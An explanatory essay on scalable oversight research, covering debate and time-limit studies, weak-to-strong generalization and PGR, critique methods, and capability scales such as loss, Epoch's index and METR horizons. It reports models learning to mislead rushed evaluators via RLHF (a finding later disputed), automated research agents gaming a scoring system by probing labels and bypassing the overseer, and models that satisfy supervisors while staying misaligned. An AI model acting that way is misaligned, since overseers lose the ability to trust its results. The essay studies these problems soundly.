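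This is good evidence that debate can correct people's beliefs without a hidden document, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options, and it is well below the 88% that people achieved with verified quotations. The participants' disadvantage may also have been partly a lack of information, since they were not specialists and some could probably have answered correctly after reading an encyclopedia article.

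### Giving the overseer too little time

A time limit gives the overseer the text but too little time to study it. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) used this design before anyone tried hiding the text. Time-limited readers did no better when they saw one argument for each of two answers. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, which did not help either.

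The time-limited debates were shorter than Michael and colleagues', and their baseline was having no arguments at all rather than consultancy. Because of these differences, the results don't establish that debate works for hidden text and fails for limited time.

Researchers cannot use a time limit to lower ability by a known amount. In pilot work for the single-turn study, readers given 120 seconds did virtually no better than readers given 60, because a second minute is little help with a story that takes a quarter of an hour to read. Having enough time does matter, though. On the questions that Michael and colleagues used, most people who had 45 seconds with the story chose a wrong answer, and everyone who had no limit chose the right one.

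Wen and colleagues, whose models became better at getting wrong answers approved, also relied on time limits. Their evaluators could consult the passage but had only three minutes, all of which they used. After RLHF with a reward model built for the task, the share of answers they misjudged rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. With a more general reward model, it rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. For programs, which evaluators had ten minutes to check, the share rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

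The time limits cannot explain these increases, because the limits were the same before and after training. The evaluators did not become careless either, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them. The limits may partly explain why error rates were high from the start, but Wen and colleagues used only one limit for each task, so nobody knows how many mistakes more time would have prevented.

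The increases are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the original code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the models to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. In the LessWrong version of their critique, they add that they do not dispute the general idea that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The criticism seems to affect the error rates from before RLHF less, and those rates are high enough to show that competent people judge poorly when rushed.

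### When the model is only faster

A model can also outpace its overseer without being better at any single piece of work. Suppose a reviewer always judges a program correctly after ten minutes, and a model no more skilled than the reviewer writes 1,000 programs a day. The reviewer can check 48 of them in eight hours. If 50 of the 1,000 are faulty, the reviewer will find two or three of them on an average day.

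The reviewer could instead look at every program for about 29 seconds, which would make the problem similar to Wen and colleagues', with an overseer who sees everything but understands little of it. A time limit for each item simulates this approach, but not checking a few items properly and leaving the rest unchecked.

Checking a random sample of 48 programs would give a rough estimate of how often the model makes mistakes, and the reviewer's verdicts on them would be sound enough to train on. But if one of the thousand programs could do serious damage, the reviewer would have about a 95% chance of missing it.

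Twenty more reviewers of the same ability would close this gap. They would help less if the programs had to work together, since each reviewer might correctly approve a share of the programs while nobody checked how the programs interacted.

### Would the overseer catch up?

These cases suggest that researchers can classify a capability gap by keeping the questions and the ground truth fixed, giving the overseer one kind of help at a time, and measuring how much the overseer's score rises.

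- **The text**, or whatever other facts the model has. If this is enough, the gap was an information gap.
- **More time.** If this is enough, the overseer was too slow or too busy, but able to do the work.
- **Training.** If a course of study is enough, the overseer lacked knowledge or skill that people can acquire.
- **Tools**, such as a search engine or software that runs tests. If these are enough, the overseer lacked a means of checking.

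Some kinds of help work only together. For example, a text is useless to someone with no time to read it. If no combination of help lets people catch up with the model, it has a lead that they cannot readily make up, which is what worries researchers about superhuman systems.

Khan and colleagues' language-model judges are the simplest case of an information gap. They scored 48% when given only the question and 92.5% when also given the story. More time or training would not have helped without the text, because nobody can work out the plot of an unknown story by reasoning alone.

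In Wen and colleagues' reading task, evaluators had the text but limited time. More time would probably have closed most of the gap, since other people had established the correct answers by reading the same passages without a time limit. In the programming task, evaluators mainly lacked the tests used to decide whether a program was correct. Each problem had an average of 34 tests, and a program had to pass them all. Running those tests would have given evaluators the right verdict at once, whereas the simple tests they wrote themselves let faulty programs through.

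In the third case, *Confirmation bias*, it is harder to say what was missing. In its second study, 106 people each answered 48 two-option questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. They saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that such answers were usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They were right about 74% of the time and GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they would have done as well by accepting all its answers.

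Search tools and a fair amount of time were not enough to settle these questions. Specialists had verified the answers, so the participants seem to have lacked the right training. More time might also have helped. The researchers told some participants that they could continue past 20 minutes, but few did.

None of the four kinds of help addresses a further problem, which is that the participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. They may have treated support for any one of its claims as support for its conclusion. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing an AI answer and averaged 73%, about the same as the main group. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study. Ten people are too few to prove much, and two others in the group did little better than chance. Still, an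 overseer with the ability, time and tools may fail to use them after seeing the model's answer. Anyone applying the test should therefore also try each kind of help on overseers who have not yet seen that answer, or they may mistake bias for a lack of ability.

Showing people arguments for both sides may reduce this bias. In the first study in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about similar topics, and half first read an argument for each answer. Those who read the arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, although their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. Neither group did better than the model alone.

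The researchers also reanalysed the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, in which people using a model had outperformed the model alone. On the MMLU questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But the pattern is also consistent with participants answering a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's answer. If they did this, they succeeded partly because of an information gap in the other direction, with people having information that the model lacked. That advantage will shrink as models acquire more information.

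## Can a small model stand in for a human overseer?

Experiments with human overseers are slow and expensive, and some participants do better at the task than researchers expect. Burns and colleagues used a small language model in place of the person. Researchers can pair a small model with any larger one and repeat the experiment as often as they like. The small model is also less able than the larger one, unlike a capable judge who has not seen the text. But it may make different mistakes from a person, and if so, success with a small model is weaker evidence about human supervision.

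### Training a large model on a small model's labels

The experiment has three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tune a small model on the correct answers to half of the questions in a dataset. This model is the *weak supervisor*.
2. The supervisor answers the other half. The researchers fine-tune a much larger model, the *student*, on those answers, including the wrong ones.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

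The researchers then test all three models on questions whose answers they have held back. The student could learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. If the student instead scores higher than the supervisor, weak-to-strong generalization has occurred.

Suppose the small model sorts film reviews into positive and negative but often misreads sarcasm, so it mislabels many sarcastic reviews. A larger model that already understands sarcasm may still learn from these labels that the task is to tell whether the reviewer liked the film. The labels then elicit an ability that the larger model already has.

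Burns and colleagues report the result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

**PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score)**

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it reached the ceiling. A negative PGR means that it did worse than its supervisor. Because PGR is a fraction of the gap, it hides how large the gap was:

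| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Student's gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | 60% | 70% | 80% | 10 points | 0.5 |
| Narrow gap | 78% | 80% | 82% | 2 points | 0.5 |

In the wide case, the supervisor gets 40% of the answers wrong and the student avoids a quarter of those errors. In the narrow case, the supervisor is almost as good as the ceiling, and the student reduces its errors by only about a tenth. The narrow case therefore provides little evidence about supervising a far more capable model. Its PGR is also more sensitive to chance. If the student scored one point higher, PGR would rise to 0.75 in the narrow case, but only to 0.55 in the wide one.

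Real results can be just as hard to compare. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used a small model that scored 25.7% on American medical exam questions to supervise two larger medical models. PGR was about 0.18 for both, although one scored 0.3 percentage points above the small model, with a ceiling of 27.6%, and the other scored 1.9 points above it, with a ceiling of 36.4%. Anyone reporting PGR should therefore also give the small model's score, the larger model's score and the ceiling.

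### What made the supervisor weaker

Burns and colleagues created the gap by varying *pretraining compute*, the amount of calculation used in a model's initial training on text. They used versions of GPT-4 in many sizes, with the same general design and pretraining data. The largest took roughly ten million times as much compute as the smallest. Their "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from this series, not GPT-2 itself.

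Compute is easy to measure and, like pretraining loss, usually correlates with general ability, but neither measures the gap between two models on a particular task. On some of the datasets, larger models did worse even when they trained on correct answers, so the "strong" model had been trained with more compute but was no better at the task.

The supervisor's ability on the task also came partly from the correct answers in step 1. A person overseeing superhuman work may have no such answers to learn from.

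### Good results on language tasks, poor ones on human preferences

Burns and colleagues ran the experiment on three kinds of task. The language tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best next move. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot responses a person had preferred, using data from ChatGPT's training.

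| Task | PGR after ordinary training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rose | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes above 0.4 when the gap was small | PGR fell | Crossing the gap in several steps |
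| Reward modelling | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Little change | Further training on the text of the responses |

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, even though they were trained only to match them. But reward modelling, the task closest to how companies train chatbots, gave the worst results. In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict people's ratings and then supplies the reward for training the chatbot. The researchers did not do the chatbot training, so they do not know how well their reward models would work once another model was being trained to score highly on them.

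In the chess experiments, the large models had seen chess games in pretraining and could solve some puzzles without fine-tuning. Some students did worse after fine-tuning with much weaker supervisors than they had before. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor even when the supervision has made it worse at the task.

Each remedy worked mainly on one kind of task. For the language tasks, the researchers changed the training objective to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It helped less, or did slight harm, when the gap between supervisor and student was small. Even the improved result was well short of GPT-4's full ability. Burns and colleagues report that GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed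 between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The chess experiments used a chain of models, a method called *bootstrapping*. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest, so the gap between each model and the next stayed small. In early tests, bootstrapping made little difference to the language tasks and none to reward modelling, where a wider gap had not lowered PGR.

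For reward modelling, they first trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot responses, without labels showing which ones people preferred. This raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2.

### Why the student does not simply copy

A student that gave the same answer as its supervisor to every question would have the same accuracy, and so a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues found that students did copy some mistakes. In reward modelling with a wide gap between student and supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.05 for reward modelling and 0.15 for the language tasks, but finding that moment requires ground truth, which a real overseer would not have.

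Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to learn, at least from limited data.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that copying limits what a student can gain. Let *E* stand for how far a model's predictions are, on average, from the correct ones, and let *D* stand for how far the student's predictions are from the supervisor's. Then, for some constant *C*:

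**E(student) ≥ E(supervisor) − C√D**

The student can improve on its supervisor only to the extent that the two disagree (*D*), but ordinary training on the supervisor's labels reduces that disagreement. If training succeeded completely, *D* would be zero and the student would be no better than its supervisor. Disagreement does not guarantee a gain, because a matching upper bound allows the student to be worse than its supervisor by the same amount.

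Collecting more labels may not solve the problem. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified model of training in which the student already has all the concepts it needs but gives them the wrong weights. Under their assumptions, some error remains however many weak labels the student receives, and some also remains if the strong model first corrects the labels using its own knowledge. They describe a procedure that would remove the error in theory, but acknowledge that it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

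### Two differences from human supervision

Weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student failing to copy its supervisor perfectly. The first of two disanalogies that Burns and colleagues discuss, *imitation saliency*, is that future models may find their supervisors easier to copy. The large models in the experiments had never been trained to predict a smaller model's answers. Future models will probably have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and be very good at predicting what people think, including what they get wrong. Such a model could fit human labels by learning to answer as a person would, leaving its superhuman ability unused. The experiments may therefore make supervision look easier than it will be.

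A small model may get a film review wrong in a haphazard way that is difficult for a student model to learn. People's shared misconceptions are easier to learn, partly because they appear throughout the pretraining data. In early experiments by Burns and colleagues with artificial errors, students generalized better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate, which suggests that this difference matters.

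"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" calls the second disanalogy *pretraining leakage*. The large models had already seen people do many of the test tasks. Their pretraining data very probably included science questions like those in one of the language datasets, and its chess games came only from players rated 1800 or higher. The labels therefore had to elicit an ability that people had already demonstrated in the data. No person can demonstrate a superhuman ability, so a model might have to learn it by trial and error, which might make it harder to elicit.

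As a partial check, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to supervise a stronger model that had learned from unlabelled images. The student still did much better than AlexNet. When Jeon and colleagues used the same pair of models, AlexNet scored 54.9%, the student 66.8% and the ceiling 74.5%, which gives a PGR of about 0.61. Elicitation can evidently work without labelled examples in pretraining. But people can recognise the objects in these pictures, so the test did not involve superhuman knowledge.

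Burns and colleagues also suggest comparing their results with experiments in which children aged about eight or nine supervise the strongest available models. This comparison would directly test whether small models and people are interchangeable as supervisors.

Bowman and colleagues' participants could also question the model, whereas the small model labels its half of the data alone and never sees the student's work. The small-model experiment therefore tests what happens after an overseer has given its best judgement, and leaves out anything the overseer might do to improve it.

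### A supervisor can know things the student does not

Under the elicitation account, the supervisor has nothing to teach the student. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two models with the same accuracy can get different questions right. They repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 of the language tasks. The supervisors had one to three billion parameters, and the students had seven to nine billion.

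| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels (the usual ceiling) | 86.3% |
| Ceiling if the student also gained everything the supervisor knew | 89.2% |

On average, the "weak" supervisor was better at the tasks than the student was before training, because the supervisor had already been fine-tuned. It was weak only compared with what the student could become, which fits the looser definition from Cotra's exchange with Demski.

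Goel and colleagues then divided the test questions according to which models answered correctly. The student trained on weak labels was right on 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the student trained on correct labels got right, which they attribute to elicitation. It was right on 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on correct labels got wrong, which they attribute to knowledge passed from the supervisor to the student. Some of those answers may have been luck, since two differently trained copies of a model will not make exactly the same mistakes. Even so, a supervisor can evidently be right on some questions that a student trained on correct labels gets wrong, even when that student scores higher overall.

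Counting the supervisor's knowledge also changes what PGR means. On the table's averages, the students recovered about 46% of the distance to the usual ceiling but only 33% of that to the higher one. A student that learned enough from its supervisor could have a PGR above 1.

To test whether differences between the models matter, Goel and colleagues devised a measure of similarity:

**similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)**

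Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. For example, if two such models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, they will agree on 82% of them. If two models agree on 91% instead, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Goel and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish that lower similarity caused the larger gains.

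In a comparison of 130 models, more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes, which would make AI systems less useful as supervisors of one another. People might have an advantage if their mistakes differ more from a model's, but these experiments included no human supervisors.

### Supervising only the easy problems

So far, "weaker" has meant that the overseer makes more mistakes across a whole set of questions. Researchers can also define the gap by difficulty. In tests of *easy-to-hard generalization*, the overseer labels easy questions reliably and does not label hard ones at all, and researchers test the model on the hard ones. Chess puzzles suit this test because they have difficulty ratings. A weak player could provide correct solutions to puzzles rated around 700, and researchers could test the model on puzzles rated above 2200.

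*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) uses people's supervision of easy problems to train an evaluator, a model that scores solutions. The researchers then apply the evaluator to harder problems, either to choose the best of several solutions or to provide the reward for further training. This method depends on the evaluator's skill carrying over to problems that nobody has labelled. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) also studies training on easy examples and presents an optimistic view of it.

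This may be a more realistic picture of some human overseers. A mathematics teacher can mark school exercises almost perfectly but may have nothing useful to say about a research-level proof. Asking the teacher to guess would only add errors for the model to copy.

However, the design assumes that overseers know where their competence ends. Some work is also hard to sort by difficulty. For example, a million-line program may consist entirely of simple functions that interact in unexpected ways.

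Good behaviour on easy questions may not extend to hard ones either. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Yang and colleagues in which strong models satisfied their supervisors on questions the supervisors knew about but remained misaligned on others.

### When the supervisor is on unfamiliar ground

In most of these experiments, the supervisor labels the same sort of material it trained on. People overseeing very advanced systems would often face material new to them. Jeon and colleagues compare this to a radiologist having to read scans from an unfamiliar machine.

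One experiment simulated the problem by having AlexNet, trained on clear images, label distorted ones. For 11 of 19 types of distortion, such as blur or noise, the student did worse than AlexNet. Further tests used wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from different years. Students averaged 46.8% on these, compared with 45.6% for AlexNet and 81.2% for the ceiling. PGR was about 0.02, far below the 0.61 that the same pair of models achieved on familiar images.

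The effect was smaller for text. On product reviews by unfamiliar customers, PGR fell from 0.31 to 0.11 for one pair of models and from 0.53 to 0.30 for another. PGR hardly changed when a supervisor that had learned to judge the helpfulness of responses had to judge their harmlessness. Students in these text experiments had more training data for the unfamiliar material than for the familiar, so the comparison probably understates how much unfamiliar material lowers PGR.

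Jeon and colleagues reduced the damage by using several supervisors. The student first trains only on examples that all the supervisors label the same way. It then learns how much weight to give each supervisor, and usually gives the most to the best one without being told which one it is. With three supervisors, average PGR on the unfamiliar images rose to 0.16. The supervisors differed only in the random settings their training started from, so they may have been less varied than a group of people. Agreement among supervisors is also a poor sign of correctness if they share a misconception.

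### Asking for criticism instead of labels

A supervisor that cannot answer a question may still give useful feedback on another model's answer. Jin and colleagues had a strong model answer a question, a weak model criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it. The weak model could make a general suggestion, such as checking a missing condition, without knowing the solution.

| Test | Strong model alone | After the weak model's critique |
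|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 61.6% | 72.1% |

The improvement is about three questions on GPQA Diamond and two on AIME, so only the IFEval result is large. The study didn't have the strong model revise its answers without a critique, so part of the improvement may come from having a second attempt.

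Another of its comparisons supports this suspicion. The researchers gave the strong model 16 attempts at each question and counted the question as correct if any attempt succeeded. On IFEval, the model scored 77.8% without critiques and 90.8% with them. It still scored 88.0% when the researchers reused, where available, critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. Critique quality mattered more on GPQA Diamond, where the score rose from 83.8% to 90.4% with ordinary critiques but was 83.3% with the harmful ones.

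Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model to answer as it would after a helpful critique. On IFEval, its accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training. More importantly, they kept a critique for training only if it led to a correct answer. That requires knowing the correct answers, so the method does not yet show how to train a model on problems that nobody can mark.

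### Automated researchers and a PGR of 0.97

In Anthropic's 2026 study *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 look for better weak-to-strong training methods. The supervisor was a model with half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had their worst results.

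Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after about 800 hours of combined work that cost roughly $18,000. The agents could propose ideas, run experiments and share findings with one another.

Several of their methods estimate which of the supervisor's labels are likely to be wrong. One of these, with a PGR of 0.78, calculates how likely each label is to be correct by comparing the supervisor's confidence in it with the strong model's own prediction. It trains the student on those probabilities, then repeats the process with the student's improved predictions.

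The figure of 0.97 probably overstates how well the methods would work elsewhere. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test. Some changed one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels. On other tasks, agents bypassed the overseer by running programs to see whether they worked, or by assuming that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was right. A high PGR can therefore come from a method that doesn't use the overseer at all. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, but Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

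Tests on new tasks are more informative. The agents' best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging programs, the latter twice the human researchers' score. Their second-best method achieved 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on programs. One of the methods brought no statistically significant improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, with Anthropic's production training system. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge, and note that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

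Several of the methods use the supervisor's confidence to decide which labels to trust. That confidence may be a worse guide when the supervisor is a person, since people can be overconfident, as Bowman and colleagues' participants were.

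## Can the gap be measured on a single scale?

Burns and colleagues described the gap between supervisor and student in terms of pretraining compute. This works tolerably within one family of models that share a design, but poorly across companies and years, because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model from 2025 might match one from 2023 while using a thirty-sixth of the compute. An experimenter who compared them by compute would mistake two equally capable models for a weak supervisor and a strong student.

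Three other scales measure what comes out of training instead of what goes in.

| Scale | What researchers record | Unit | Better models score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | How badly a model predicts text it has not seen | Nats per token, a logarithmic unit of surprise | Lower |
| Capability index | Results on many benchmarks, fitted to one number per model | Points, with an arbitrary zero and spacing | Higher |
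| Time horizon | How long people take over tasks that the model completes half the time | Hours of human work | Higher |

If one of these scales measured the capability gap well, researchers could compare experiments that now have little in common. For example, they could ask whether debate still helps across a gap twice as wide as the one Kenton and colleagues tested.

### Pretraining loss

A language model first learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate the loss. The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a test text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results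 to get the loss.

If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. Its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, would be 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. A loss of zero would require perfect prediction, which is impossible because nobody's writing is fully predictable.

A model's loss per token depends on how it splits text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5. Another treats the word as a single token and gives it 0.25. Both assign the whole word a probability of 0.25, but the first has a loss of 0.69 per token and the second has a loss of 1.39.

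Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model gains from later training. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for results such as working code or correct solutions.

### A capability index

A single benchmark can compare models for only a few years. On MMLU, the exam-style test that Bowman and colleagues used, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-2 did barely better than guessing, so MMLU could not have distinguished it from a much worse model. The test can no longer distinguish the best models from one another either, because about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, which makes scores much above 93% impossible without cheating.

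Ho and colleagues get round this by linking about 40 benchmarks of varying difficulty. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model has one unknown, its capability. Each benchmark has two, its difficulty and a slope that describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. In a standard version, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

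**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))**

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models one, two and three units more capable should score 73%, 88% and 95%. A rise from 88% to 95% therefore reflects the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 73%. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' results connect those tests.

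This research became the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of 154, with a confidence interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. A lead of one or two points therefore does not establish which of two models is more capable. Like an Elo rating, a score has meaning only in comparison with other scores on the same index.

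Ho and colleagues acknowledge that giving each model a single number is an oversimplification. The index also has the same faults as its benchmarks, since developers can train for them and they seldom capture the complications of real work.

### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve relating the model's success to the logarithm of human time, and the model's horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a person 12 hours, though it may not take 12 hours itself.

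The scale is reliable only within the range its tasks cover. Cotra (2026), who had joined METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's task set was nearly exhausted in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set contained few very long tasks, and METR had guessed how long many of those would take a human.

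METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), raised this ceiling by adding tasks that should take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The top readings have therefore risen from about 12 hours of human work to roughly 40 in eight months, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, METR would need tasks that take people about 400 hours within a year.

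Equal multiples of the time a task takes humans are not equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

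Individual horizon estimates are also less certain than the trend. METR estimates how long a task takes humans by averaging the times of successful attempts. When a LessWrong contributor varied this part of the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

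### Pachocki's proposal

The argument about scales became practical in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI companies use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, included the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had measured on a fixed sample of its internal code that the models had not trained on.

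The table gives the figures and the abilities Pachocki connects with them, as reported in KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The third column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave the correct next token.

| Model | Loss | Probability of correct token | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation; the first ChatGPT |
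| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | above 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Pachocki expects further transformative abilities but does not know which |

Soon after OpenAI switched to the model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems began appearing one after another in a single internal chat thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring will keep up.

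The proposal is therefore to set "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to reach a named milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. The companies would then move on to the next limit. In effect, the rule would restrict how far a model's capability could get ahead of its overseers' ability to supervise it.

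The speed of recent change makes this question more urgent. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times faster. Part of this acceleration could be an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) relays such a concern from the philosopher Toby Ord and adds that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. It also mentions a worry that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

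Pachocki concedes several weaknesses, including that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would be about the same size. If the lowest possible loss were 0.60, the first fall would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable loss and the second would remove half. Gaps of the same size on the scale could then be very different in practice.

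### Kaplan's reply, and two models in reverse order

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, these are that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning (RL) adds, that developers can change the number by organising training or formatting the test differently, and that a limit on loss would push companies towards more RL, which may be the more dangerous way to make a model capable.

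Each company also measures loss with its own code, so Kaplan considers only the slopes of their curves comparable, not the loss values. Testing all the models on the same text, and scoring them per character instead of per token, would solve part of this problem. But each company would have to avoid training on that text, even by accident, and trust the others to do the same.

Kaplan's examples pair OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. The reference page *Epoch AI* describes that index as an adaptation of Epoch's that uses hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. The figures below come from oaoage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports the same index scores for GPT-4o and o3.

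| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Suppose a researcher wants to use GPT-4.5 and o3 in an oversight experiment and has to decide which should be the weaker overseer. The researcher would choose o3 based on loss, because its loss is 0.026 higher, but GPT-4.5 based on the index, because it scores 12 points lower. Changing scales would therefore mean swapping the models' roles. If the roles stayed the same, a result that counted as successful oversight of a stronger model on one scale would count as ordinary supervision by a stronger model on the other.

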